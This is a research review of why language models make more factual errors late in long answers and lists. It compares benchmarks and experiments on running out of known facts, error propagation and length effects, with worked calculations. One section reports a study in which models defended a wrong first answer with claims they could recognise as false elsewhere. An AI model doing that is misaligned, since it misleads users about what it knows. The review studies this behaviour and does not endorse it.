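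The automatic judge also marks a question as wrong if the answer doesn't address it, and the researchers had told the models to be clear and concise. If small models tend to skip the last question or two, their accuracy would fall even if they stated nothing false, but their precision, as usually defined, wouldn't fall.

A model might skip a late question because it handles the end of a long request less well. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that models follow later rules in a list of instructions less reliably, with the loss growing by a factor of about 1.7 each time a rule's position in the list doubles. SLAQ, the test by ul Islam and colleagues, can't separate the effect of position in the request from that of position in the answer, because models normally answer questions in the order asked. But the first few rules in *Instruction Capacity* suffered almost no loss, so five questions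 seem too few for position in the request to explain SLAQ's 21-point drop, unless the small models tested there are much worse at handling later items.

When the prompt sets the order, the hardest items can also fall somewhere other than the end. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), models had to arrange US presidents by date. Errors clustered at the positions of the mid-19th-century presidents. James Polk and Andrew Jackson were among those most often missing, while models often added recent presidents who weren't on the given list. Errors were measured by how far each name was from its correct place, so one missing name could also displace its neighbours. Even so, errors were more common for less well-known presidents, and the end of the list, which held famous recent names, was not the worst part.

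### Streaks of right and wrong answers

ul Islam and colleagues also found that right and wrong answers came in streaks. If a model had just given a wrong answer, it got the next question right 30% of the time. If it had got all of the first four right, it got the fifth right 57% of the time. Going the other way, accuracy was 45% after a correct answer and 24% after three wrong ones in a row. The researchers call this momentum, and take it as evidence that errors lead to more errors and successes to more successes.

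Streaks like these also arise when no answer affects any other. Suppose half the topics are easy, with each question answered correctly 60% of the time, and half are hard, with 20%. Within a topic, each answer is independent of the rest. A model that gets the first four questions right is almost certainly on an easy topic:

$$P(\text{easy} \mid \text{four right}) = \frac{0.6^4}{0.6^4 + 0.2^4} \approx 0.99$$

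Its chance of getting the fifth right is therefore close to 60%. If it gets the first three wrong, the chance that the topic is easy drops to about 11%, and its chance of getting the next one right is

$$0.11 \times 0.6 + 0.89 \times 0.2 \approx 0.24$$

| | Two kinds of topic, independent answers | Measured in SLAQ |
|---|---|---|
| After a wrong answer | 33% | 30% |
| After a correct answer | 50% | 45% |
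| After four correct answers | 60% | 57% |
| After three wrong answers | 24% | 24% |

The invented example assumes no error propagation, yet its results come close to all four measured figures. It also plausibly describes the test, since half the topics came from popular pages and half from obscure ones. Pooling 16 models adds to the effect, because strong models tend to produce runs of right answers and weak models runs of wrong ones.

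The example leaves out the fall in accuracy from the first question to the fifth. In the real data, 30.1% of fifth answers were right overall, compared with 57% of those that followed four correct answers, which is a bigger jump than in the example. This could be because the topics varied more in difficulty, with some very easy and others nearly impossible, or because one answer influenced the next.

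The separate questions could help here as well, because a model that answers each one in its own conversation can't be affected by its other answers. If right and wrong answers still cluster by topic just as much, the topics and the models explain the streaks. If they cluster more in the long answers, earlier answers may be affecting later ones, and experiments that change the preceding text could test this directly.

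### Lists of three to eight items

ListQA, a benchmark by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, tests 34 much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its main score combines precision and recall (the share of the reference answers that the model found). GPT-5.4 had the highest score without extended reasoning, at 36.5 out of 100, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.7 with extended reasoning.

The gap between three-item lists and longer ones was small, and it hardly grew as the longer lists went from four answers to eight. Asking for extra details about each entry, such as a year or a result, had a much larger effect. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5 on plain lists and 24.9 on lists with these details.

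These scores measure the effect of list length, not position, and the lists are short, with a mean of 4.7 entries and none above eight. Accuracy may have little room to decline in such lists, because an easy question's list may end before the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably, and the model may get even the first answer wrong on a hard question.

Many lists seem to be of the second kind. When people marked 200 of GPT-5.4's answers by hand, average precision was about 35%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on 39% of the questions. No item in those answers counted as correct, so its accuracy at position 1 can't have been higher than 61% across all the questions. A small part of this reflects answers in the wrong format, and an item with several details counts only if the details are right too. Still, in a test this hard, many of the errors come at the start of the list.

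Models scored much higher when given the Wikipedia page, which shows that much of the problem was missing knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6 to 84.7, and Ministral 3 3B, one of the smallest models, rose from 3.3 to 37.6. Extended reasoning added only 3 to 9 points in the models tested both with and without it. A model can evidently write a list of this length accurately when it has the facts, which is evidence against length itself being a major cause of errors in short lists. Length could still be a major cause in longer lists.

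ListQA comes closest to a result on position in its 1,319 questions that require a particular order. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on these questions fell from 55.5 to 43.1 when an item had to be in the right place to count. The drop shows that the model often lists the right items in the wrong order, but not whether later items are more often false. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran could plot the error rate by position from the answers they already have, including 3,313 items that people marked as right or wrong.

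### Long lists built with web search

Other benchmarks require lists long enough to show a decline in accuracy late in the list. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 200 tasks in which a system must search the web and fill in a large table. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue. The full answer has 533 rows, or 2,665 facts. Chinese tasks require about 2,000 facts on average, and English tasks about 940.

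The best system tested got 5.1% of the tables completely right, and people working alone got 20%. These scores make the results look worse than they are, because a single wrong or missing fact fails the whole table. If each fact in a table of 1,000 had a 99.9% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, only 37% of such tables would be perfect.

Scores for single facts are more useful here. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) reports tests on the same tasks in which six systems had a precision of 78% to 84% and found 70% to 80% of the facts they should have. Both papers find that search systems leave out more facts than they get wrong. Errors may also cluster within rows. If errors were independent and precision were 83%, about 39% of rows with five facts would be fully correct. In *SearchOS-V1*, 57% to 59% of rows were fully correct, although tables with fewer columns could explain part of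 that difference.

Search systems can also add false items after finding all the true ones, as the models did with the Olympic rings. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) counted this error separately in *DeepSearchQA* across 900 questions, most of which call for several searches and many of which have a list as the answer. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent answered 66% of the questions exactly right. On another 10%, it found every correct item but added at least one wrong one. GPT-5 Pro did this on 8%. The remaining failures included answers that stopped too early and missed some true items.

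Gupta and colleagues treat the order of items as irrelevant and don't record where surplus items appeared, though the end of a list would be an obvious place to look for them. *WideSearch* matches rows by a key, such as the date of a concert, so its scores don't depend on position either. Nobody seems to have plotted errors against position for either benchmark, even though the finished answers contain everything needed to do so.

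Such a curve would be harder to interpret than one for a list written from training. The concert task requires chronological order, so the last rows are the most recent concerts. These may be better documented online than those of 2010, so accuracy could rise towards the end of the table. Some systems also divide the work among several copies of a model searching in parallel, and a main model assembles the results, so the system may have found the facts in row 500 before those in row 5. To test whether accuracy falls as the work goes on, researchers would need a log of when the system found each fact, as well as the fact's row in the final table.

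## Experiments that change the preceding text to find the cause

The end of a finished answer tends to have the hardest facts, the most accumulated errors and the most preceding text. An experimenter can separate these factors by changing one and holding the others fixed. Two teams have tried this and reached conclusions that seem to conflict, probably largely because they tested different tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested recall of facts in biographies and concluded that the model runs out of well-known facts and that earlier errors hardly matter. Amit and colleagues tested copying and calculation and concluded that earlier errors matter a great deal and that length has a separate effect.

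### Three tests on biographies

Zhao and colleagues wanted to explain why the precision of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o was four points lower in 500-word biographies than in 100-word ones. Precision also fell, from 98.1% to 96.9%, in descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Palace of Versailles and the Hendra virus. Measuring such small drops requires accurate fact-checking. Their checker looks for each fact on Wikipedia, then searches Google for any fact that Wikipedia doesn't support. It agreed with human judges on 89% of facts.

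They tested error propagation in two ways. One was to see whether errors sit close together. They marked each fact in a biography 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong, then computed the autocorrelation, which measures how well the mark on one fact predicts the mark on the fact $k$ places later:

$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}\, d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

Here $d_t$ is the mark on fact $t$ minus the average mark in that biography, and $N$ is the number of facts. In a biography of ten facts with two errors, $r_1$ is 0.35 if facts 5 and 6 are wrong and about −0.28 if facts 3 and 8 are wrong. In GPT-4o's biographies, the average autocorrelation was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart. GPT-3.5 gave much the same result, and Llama 3.1 8B gave 0.18 for neighbours.

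A fact is slightly more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong. The earlier error may not have caused the later one, because neighbouring facts often come from the same sentence and concern the same obscure event.

The formula subtracts each biography's error rate, so a hard subject can't create a correlation just by having more errors, as it can in the streaks that ul Islam and colleagues found. But the subtraction hides one kind of propagation. Suppose a wrong birthplace in the first sentence raised the error rate from 5% to 20% for the rest of the biography. The later errors would be more frequent but no more clustered, and the autocorrelation would stay near zero.

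The other test can detect a lasting effect of this kind. Zhao and colleagues had a model falsify the first sentence of each biography, then let GPT-4o continue from both the original and the false version. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Part of the biography | Precision after the original first sentence | Precision after the falsified first sentence |
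|---|---|---|
| First sentence itself | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.79% | 91.17% |

Later precision didn't fall, but the edit was small. It changed only some of the facts in the falsified sentence, leaving it 83% correct. If a typical first sentence has five facts, the edit added less than one false fact per biography, and about sixty facts followed.

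A changed birth date also has few implications for what the model writes next. In another case, the edit changed the radio host Mike Trivisonno's city from Cleveland to Cincinnati, but GPT-4o correctly placed his show in Cleveland immediately afterward. It also left out his birth date, which it had got wrong in the original. Such omissions may be why precision rose slightly. One small early error evidently does little harm to later accuracy, but ten might do more.

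Zhao and colleagues tested length burden by asking for biographies in two parts. The first part covered the person's early life or personal life and ran from 100 to 500 words. The second part covered the person's career in about 200 words, and they scored only that part. When early life came first, the career part's precision was 92.50% after 100 words and 92.26% after about 400. When personal life came first, it was 92.49% after about 150 words and 92.79% after 450.

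This is good evidence against a length burden in answers of ordinary size. It is weaker evidence for long answers, because a list of forty items with a sentence on each can run well past 450 words. A public figure's career is also often the best-documented part of their life, so GPT-4o may reproduce those facts too accurately for a slight disturbance to have a visible effect.

The career test also provides evidence about error propagation. GPT-4o's precision averaged 82.5% when it wrote 400 words on early life and, separately, 400 words on personal life, so the longer first parts probably contained many errors. The career sections that followed them were still more than 92% correct.

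### One topic or two in 400 words

To test exhaustion as a cause, Zhao and colleagues kept the total at about 400 words and changed the number of topics. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic or 200 words on each of two. Precision was higher with two topics for all three pairs tested. The smallest gain was 2.25 points, for early life and career (from 86.02% to 88.27%), and the largest was 2.86 points, for early life and personal life (from 82.49% to 85.35%). Both topics counted equally in both conditions, and the two-topic requests used both orders, so neither length nor the choice of topics can explain the gain.

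The difference is in how much detail the model has to find. A rough calculation shows how much weaker the extra detail may be. Suppose the first 200 words of a one-topic answer are as accurate as a 200-word section in a two-topic answer. For early life and career, the remaining 200 words must then have a precision of

$$2 \times 86.02 - 88.27 = 83.8\%,$$

which is 4.5 points lower. For early life and personal life the same calculation gives 79.6%, or 5.7 points lower.

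However, the experiment doesn't show that the weaker facts come later. The request states how much to write, so GPT-4o might spread weaker facts throughout the text. Exhaustion can explain a position effect only if extra detail is less reliable and the model also puts that detail late. This test supports the first condition. Support for the second comes from other evidence, such as lists of Olympic colours and similar sets, where the models Ivgi and colleagues tested usually gave the true items before the invented ones.

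Errors that propagate within a topic could also produce the gain. If the model names the wrong school, it might then name the wrong classmates and teachers, without affecting what it writes about the person's career. One-topic answers would then contain more propagated errors than two-topic answers of the same length. Asking GPT-4o about the extra facts one at a time would help test this explanation.

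### Tasks with a single right answer

Amit and colleagues avoided fact-checking altogether. Their benchmark, SALT, consists of tasks for which a program can compute the one right answer. The main results cover six tasks:

- multiplying two matrices;
- multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of another, which is called a Kronecker product;
- predicting the output of a short program;
- working out which variables in a set of logical formulas are true;
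- picking out every word of one kind from a passage;
- translating a string of DNA letters.

The correct answers to the six tasks contain nearly 55,000 items, and the team tested more than 50 models, from very small ones to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each request contains everything the model needs, so the model can't run out of known facts, and any decline must have another cause.

Accuracy was higher early in the answers than late. If all the earlier items were right, the next one usually was too, but if 15% of them were wrong, accuracy from then on was only about 50%. Most of the tasks showed this pattern, though it was stronger for Kronecker products and weaker for program outputs. Asking the model to reason step by step did not change the pattern.

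These figures come from unedited answers, so weak models and hard tasks could produce the pattern even if no error influences another.

### How one omission can make later items count as wrong

SALT's position-by-position matching creates another problem, and the DNA task shows how large it can get. In this task, the model must write the letter that pairs with each letter in the request (A with T, and C with G).

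Imagine a model that never misapplies the rule but has a 1% chance of skipping a letter at each step. After a skip, everything it writes stands one place too early. In a random string, each displaced letter will match the expected one only about a quarter of the time, by luck. Measured accuracy at position $k$ is then

$$A(k) = 0.99^k + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - 0.99^k\right)$$

The model is equally likely to skip a letter at any position, yet its accuracy falls from 93% at position 10 to 70% at position 50 and 52% at position 100, because most letters after a skip count as wrong. For the same reason, past errors seem to predict future ones.

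Amit and colleagues rescored the answers with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to align two genetic sequences. It allows gaps and finds the alignment with the most matches in the right order. Rescoring consistently raised precision, especially in the logic task, where models must list variables in ascending order and one missing variable displaces all those after it. The comparison covers overall precision, not the position curve, so it isn't clear how much of the curve's decline comes from displaced items.

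The main results still use strict matching, partly because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is a real mistake. That is reasonable for matrices, but a correct entry in a list of birds is correct in any position.

They also argue that realignment can distort precision. In their example, the right answer is 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and the model writes 1, 3. They say that realignment lowers precision from 50% under strict matching to 40%. But realignment matches both of the model's numbers, so by their definition precision should rise to 100%. The three missing numbers should lower only the separate score for omissions.

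Testers can avoid errors caused by matching list items by position if they check each item against the full set of correct items. Matching by position is needed only when the order is part of the answer, as in a ranking. Answers to a series of fixed questions can be matched safely if each one repeats its question's number or subject.

### Edits to earlier DNA letters

To test cause and effect, Amit and colleagues edited the models' own DNA answers. They chose a target position, changed some of the letters before it and had the model write the target letter again. Some edits corrected wrong letters, and others replaced right letters with wrong ones. The team compared each result with what the same model wrote at that position after its unedited text. The analysis used about 51,000 results.

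DNA translation suits this experiment because the correct letter depends only on the request, so editing the model's earlier output never changes what it should write next. Position and difficulty are usually confounded, but here late letters are no harder to translate than early ones.

Edits that made the preceding text less accurate lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 percentage points on average, and edits that made it more accurate raised that chance by 12 points. Amit and colleagues then estimated separate effects for the whole preceding text and for its last ten letters, each adjusted for the other. The slopes were 0.37 for the whole text and 0.19 for the last ten letters. A slope of 0.37 means that making another 10% of the preceding letters wrong lowers accuracy on the next letter by about 3.7 points. This is an average, because the true relationship is curved.

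They conclude that the error rate in the whole text matters about twice as much as the error rate in the recent part. This is true for equal percentage-point increases in the two rates, but a single recent error does more than three times as much harm as an old one. Suppose the model has written 50 letters. One more error among the first 40 raises the overall error rate by 2 points, which lowers accuracy on the next letter by about 0.7 points. One more error among the last ten also raises the recent error rate by 10 points, and the two increases together lower accuracy by about 2.6 points. Old errors have the larger total effect in a long answer because there are more of them.

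One possible explanation for why a wrong letter affects the next one, even though the rule never changes, is that the model loses its place. To write letter 60, it has to find letter 60 in the request, and the letters it has already written can help because each corresponds to a letter in the request. Wrong letters would make that correspondence harder to find. Amit and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, much of the effect is specific to copying and wouldn't occur in a list of birds, where the model has no source text to follow.

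They also estimated how accuracy changes as the preceding text grows while its share of correct letters stays the same. Accuracy fell by about 43 points in total, and 95% of that drop had occurred by the time the preceding text reached about 67 letters. They describe the effect of length as one that soon levels off, and treat the correctness of the earlier text as the main influence.

The details suggest a larger role for length. When all the preceding letters are correct, estimated accuracy falls from 92% at the start to 23% at the longest length. Guessing among four letters gives 25%, so accuracy had almost no room to fall further. The effect of length may therefore level off because the alphabet is so small, and it might keep growing in a task where a guess is almost never right.

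The length estimate is weaker evidence than the edits because nobody varied the length at random, which is why Amit and colleagues call it an association. Even so, a drop of almost 70 points with no earlier errors suggests that length itself substantially hurts performance in this task.

### Errors and length in a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, controlled the earlier errors in a different task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

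When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. But errors in the history lowered accuracy even in these large models, and more errors lowered it further.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, earlier errors didn't reduce their accuracy at turn 100, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

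This result may not extend to lists. The models in the experiment could reason at every turn, whereas a model listing forty birds usually reasons once and then writes the whole list. In SALT, where reasoning models also write a long final answer in one go, accuracy still fell steeply after errors. But these answers were unedited, so hard tasks could explain the drop.

### Snowballing within one answer

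Error propagation is often called snowballing, after *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), an early study of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The study used 1,500 new yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models answered yes or no in the first word more than 95% of the time, before showing any working, and were usually wrong. They then defended the wrong answer with false claims. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

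When Zhang and colleagues asked about those false claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. They concluded that the models had made the claims to stay consistent with their first answer, not because they lacked knowledge. The percentages may overstate how well the models recognized their errors, because every claim tested this way was false, and a model that tended to say "no" would also have scored well.

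The result has limited relevance to lists because an item in a list doesn't have to support the one before it, as a false factorisation supports the answer before it. The result also comes from models that answered before doing any working. Asking them to think step by step greatly reduced the wrong answers, though false claims still followed early mistakes in the reasoning.

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested whether the truth of the first claim matters. They collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions in which a wrong fact led to further claims, replaced the wrong fact with the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, which looks like strong evidence that errors propagate.

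But replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked just as well. Among the answers that allowed a comparison, 61% had no later errors after the new wrong fact and 55% had none after the correct one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Part of the improvement probably comes from how the researchers selected the answers. They picked ones in which a wrong fact led to further claims, and most of those had later errors, so almost any new continuation would tend to have fewer. Rewording the original wrong fact without changing its meaning would show how large the effect of selection is.

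When Sadi and colleagues asked the questions again directly, the models got 2 of the 111 right. On obscure subjects like these, the errors seem to begin with missing knowledge, and the models then add unsupported detail whether or not the first claim is true.

### Why the two main studies disagree

The experiments differ most in their tasks. In a biography, the model recalls each fact from training, and its accuracy depends mainly on how well it learned the fact. In DNA translation, it knows the rule perfectly but has to apply it at the right place, perhaps a hundred times. Earlier text can easily make the model lose its place or carry a total forward incorrectly. Results also depend on the details of such tasks. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a simple counter, which rose by one each time, over a length at which models failed to maintain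 the running total in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

The two studies also changed very different amounts of text. Zhao and colleagues falsified part of one sentence, while Amit and colleagues could change many letters at once. Suppose that earlier errors did as much harm in biographies as in DNA strings, with a slope of 0.37, and that the first sentence has five facts. Because the falsified sentence would make up a shrinking share of the text as the biography grew, a rough calculation puts the drop in precision over the next sixty facts at only about one point. A comparison of 183 biographies could miss a drop that small, so the falsified-sentence test doesn't rule out an effect as strong as the one in SALT.

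The career sections are harder to reconcile with SALT's raw association between past and future errors. In SALT, an earlier error rate of 15% was associated with later accuracy of about 50%. GPT-4o's longer passages on early and personal life may have had a similar error rate, but the career sections after them were 92% correct. The cause of the low later accuracy in SALT therefore doesn't carry over to biographies.

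Larger numbers of errors can also make models less accurate on factual questions. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers to a multiple-choice science question into the conversation before asking seven open models to answer it. The models often repeated the wrong answers, and became more susceptible as the number of earlier answers grew. However, all the answers concerned the same question, whereas in a list, copying an earlier error would produce an obvious duplicate rather than a new false item.

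Differences between models may explain some of the disagreement about length. Zhao and colleagues tested length only on GPT-4o, while SALT includes many small models. In the running-total experiment, length hurt mainly small models, so GPT-4o's steady precision after 400 words is consistent with its large size. Some kinds of added length may still hurt large models, however. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* cites work by Du and colleagues (2025) in which longer inputs lowered performance even when the added text was blank space.

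### Which cause best fits factual lists

For lists of facts that a model writes from training, the best-supported cause is exhaustion, meaning that the model runs out of facts it knows. GPT-4o became less accurate when it needed more detail on the same topic, but not when it had only written more words. Similarly, when Zheng and colleagues cropped pictures to leave less to describe, invented objects appeared earlier. This evidence is indirect because none of the experiments used a long list of separate items.

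Error propagation is plausible when items depend on one another or when a large share of the earlier items are wrong. The evidence for a length burden comes mostly from copying and calculation tasks. GPT-4o showed no length burden in biographies, and a plain list of forty names is short compared with those.

If errors in early items cause errors in later ones, correcting the early items or reasoning before each new item should make the later items more accurate. Neither fix would supply facts that the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a limit of this kind, an "information ceiling" on what extra reasoning can add.

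Editing an ordinary list would be a poor way to distinguish between the causes. Suppose an experimenter replaces twenty correct birds in a half-finished list with incorrect ones. This adds errors, but it also makes the twenty correct birds available to be listed again, which may make the next item easier to get right. The two effects would partly cancel, making propagation look weaker than it is.

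A better experiment would be to ask the model for a separate fact about each item. For example, the model could list forty birds in its own order and give the scientific name of each. The experimenter would then ask for the same forty scientific names under different conditions. The table shows the results expected from each cause acting alone.

| What the experimenter does | Exhaustion | Error propagation | Length burden |
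|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about each bird in a new conversation | Birds from late in the original list still do worse | Late birds do as well as early ones | Late birds do as well as early ones |
| Asks about all forty in random order | Flat curve | Falling curve | Falling curve |
| Uses random order and corrects every earlier answer | Flat curve | Flat curve | Falling curve |
| Uses random order and falsifies half the earlier answers | Same accuracy as with corrected answers | Lower accuracy than with corrected answers | Same accuracy as with corrected answers |

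The causes could also act together, in which case the size of each difference would show how much each one contributes. The experimenter should run the test both with and without reasoning before the answer. The false names should come from birds that aren't on the list, so that an edit doesn't reveal a later answer.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, the experiment would need about 1,100 early items and 1,100 late ones. If the experimenter compares the first thirteen birds with the last thirteen in each list of forty, that would take about 85 lists, and somewhat more if errors cluster by topic.

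## How a model picks the next item

If a model makes more errors late in a list because it has run out of facts it has learned well, it must usually list those facts first. The prompt usually doesn't specify this order, but it can arise because the model repeatedly picks a probable item while avoiding repeats.

Some direct evidence suggests that models list famous items first. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) gave a model a question and its right answer, then told it to pretend not to know the answer and list up to 20 wrong ones. Answers with more Wikipedia page views tended to come earlier on questions from four datasets. The order was not significantly related to the model's plausibility ratings. Because all the answers were wrong by design, the result doesn't show whether an item's position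 predicts its accuracy.

### How a model avoids repeating an item

To name a second city in a country, a model has to recall the country's cities and avoid repeating the one it has just named. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They found that at each step these models raise the scores of all three answers, then lower the scores of those already in the list.

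Models of this kind process text in a series of layers, and both of these have 32. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on the information at a single position. Yan and Jia converted the output of each part into scores for words, as if it were the model's final output. In the middle layers, attention carried the name of the country to the place where the next city would appear. The feed-forward parts then raised the scores of all three cities, including any that the model had already named. From about layer 28, attention lowered the scores of the cities already named, and the feed-forward parts lowered them further.

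Scores like these show what information is present, but not whether the model's answer depends on it. To test this, Yan and Jia scrambled the tokens for the country or for the earlier answers, restored the original values at selected places and measured how much the probability of the model's answer recovered. Restoring the right places raised it by about 55 percentage points, so the answer depends on both the country and the earlier answers.

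Two more tests measured how earlier answers affect the next one. In isolation, the information that attention takes from an earlier city lowered that city's own score. With attention to the earlier cities blocked, the feed-forward parts gave less support to new ones. An item already in the list thus makes its own repetition less likely and helps to bring up further items.

Yan and Jia analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct. These made up about 70% of the city lists but only 10% to 15% of the song and film lists, partly because a correct title in a slightly different form counted as wrong. Their account therefore explains how a model lists things correctly, but not why it makes errors late in a list. They tracked only the three answers the model went on to give, so we don't know whether a country's twentieth city gets the same boost.

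### Why the strongest items come first

A small calculation shows how picking and suppressing can produce an order. Suppose a model has five candidates, with strengths of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. An item's strength is the probability that the model would name it first. After each choice, the model removes that item and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$P(\text{item } i \text{ is next}) = \frac{s_i}{\text{sum of the strengths not yet used}}$$

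Here $s_i$ is the strength of item $i$. If the model always picks the strongest candidate left, the list goes as follows.

| Position | Original strength | Strength left before the choice | Probability when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Each item the model picks is a weaker candidate than the one before, but its probability is higher because fewer candidates share the total probability. A high probability late in a list can therefore result just from having few alternatives left.

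Chatbots usually sample instead of always taking the strongest candidate, so items don't always appear in order of strength. With these strengths, sampling gives exactly the order in the table only 4% of the time. Weaker items still tend to come later. The weakest item comes last in 44% of lists, while the strongest comes last in only 3%.

### When the list turns to guesses

So far every candidate is true and the list ends when they run out. Now add ten wrong candidates with a strength of 0.03 each, and an option to stop. If the model always picks the strongest option left, the result depends on the strength of stopping:

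- At 0.10, the model gives four true items and stops, leaving out the fifth.
- At 0.05, it gives all five true items and stops.
- At 0.01, it gives the five true items and then all ten wrong ones.

In this version, the model switches to guessing suddenly, when every remaining true item is weaker than the best wrong one and stopping is weaker still.

If the model samples, the shift is gradual and comes earlier. The table assumes that stopping has a strength of 0.05 and that the model has so far given only true items, strongest first.

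| True items already given | Next is true | Next is wrong | Model stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| 1 | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| 3 | 36% | 55% | 9% |
| 4 | 19% | 70% | 12% |
| 5 | 0% | 86% | 14% |

After three true items, the next one is more likely to be wrong than right. Each of the two remaining true items is much more likely than any single wrong candidate, but there are so many wrong candidates that their combined probability is higher. This fits the finding by Ivgi and colleagues that Pythia-12B gave fewer correct answers and more invented ones at higher temperatures.

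### Where the calculation is too simple

The calculation assumes that stronger candidates are more often true, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the paper predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Rarely mentioned facts are thus a source of errors, and they are also likely to be weak candidates.

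But a famous wrong answer can be strong too. Mozafari and colleagues give the example of Shanghai as a wrong answer to a question about China's capital. In the calculation, a wrong candidate with a strength of 0.20 would come third, ahead of three true items. A list can therefore contain an early error even when the model has not run out of true items.

The calculation also assumes that the model never repeats an item. If naming an item removed only 90% of its strength, the strongest item would drop from 0.40 to 0.04. That is still above the 0.03 of the wrong candidates, so the model would repeat the item before naming any of them. If naming removed 95%, the item would drop to 0.02 and the wrong candidates would come first. Ivgi and colleagues observed invented items before repeats, which fits the stronger suppression.

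The strength of each candidate item also changes as the list grows, because writing one item strengthens related ones. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models wrote runs of related animals, such as farm animals, before switching to another group. The next item had a lower probability at a switch than within a run.

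For four of the models, Leckie and colleagues also estimated which 25 words were most active inside the model at each step. A model was more likely to switch groups when these words included fewer animals from the current group that it hadn't yet named. In three of the four models, this count predicted a switch better than the total number of animals left in the group. These models seem to switch when they run out of easily available animals, even if the group has others.

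Leckie and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity to test whether it causes the switching. In Gemma 2 9B, they raised the share of items that began a new group from 29% to 70%, and in the other direction lowered it to 7%. In one of their example lists, a model that listed mostly farm animals and pets named the cow four times, so the suppression of repeats isn't complete even in an easy task.

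Runs of related items make the decline in strength uneven. Suppose the seabirds on a list have strengths of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.04, and the ducks have strengths of 0.15, 0.08 and 0.03. A model that lists the seabirds first puts its strongest duck fourth, after two weaker seabirds. Strength still falls on average, but the riskiest items may be at the end of each run, not only at the end of the list. Leckie and colleagues didn't study false items, so nobody has tested whether errors follow this pattern.

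### Alphabetical and chronological lists

In an alphabetical list of birds, a bird's position should be unrelated to how well the model learned about it. If late errors come from items the model learned less well, the error rate should therefore be the same at every position, as in a shuffled list. A chronological list is a less clean test because the model may have learned more about recent events than old ones.

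Models often list items in a conventional order without being asked. Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Canonical Order Problem*, tested 37 sets with a fixed membership, such as the planets and the popes. Gemma 3 12B, for example, usually lists the German states alphabetically. For 12 of the sets, they supplied the first item of a list and examined how this model ranked the rest. When they supplied the item that usually comes first, the later layers ranked the others roughly in the usual order, with a correlation of about 0.5. When they supplied the item that usually comes last, the correlation mostly disappeared. For familiar sets like these, the item the model ranks highest is often the usual neighbour of the previous item rather than the most famous item left.

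Schrader and colleagues also measured how well the models completed the sets. The table shows the results for sets with more than 50 members, on a 100-point scale that counts both wrong and missing items.

| What the researchers supplied | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.9 | 85.1 |
| The usual first item | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| One random item | 72.8 | 81.6 |
| Several items in random order | 48.2 | 57.5 |

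Supplying several items in random order lowered the scores a great deal, so these models recall the sets much better in the usual order. Supplying the usual first item worked best in only nine of the twelve combinations of Gemma model and set size, although Schrader and colleagues conclude that it works best overall.

The large drops also complicate the experiments that would shuffle a list to separate the effect of position from the effect of difficulty. Shuffling could make items harder to recall if the model has to find them without their usual neighbours. Naming each item in the request, as in a set of forty questions about forty birds, avoids most of this problem.

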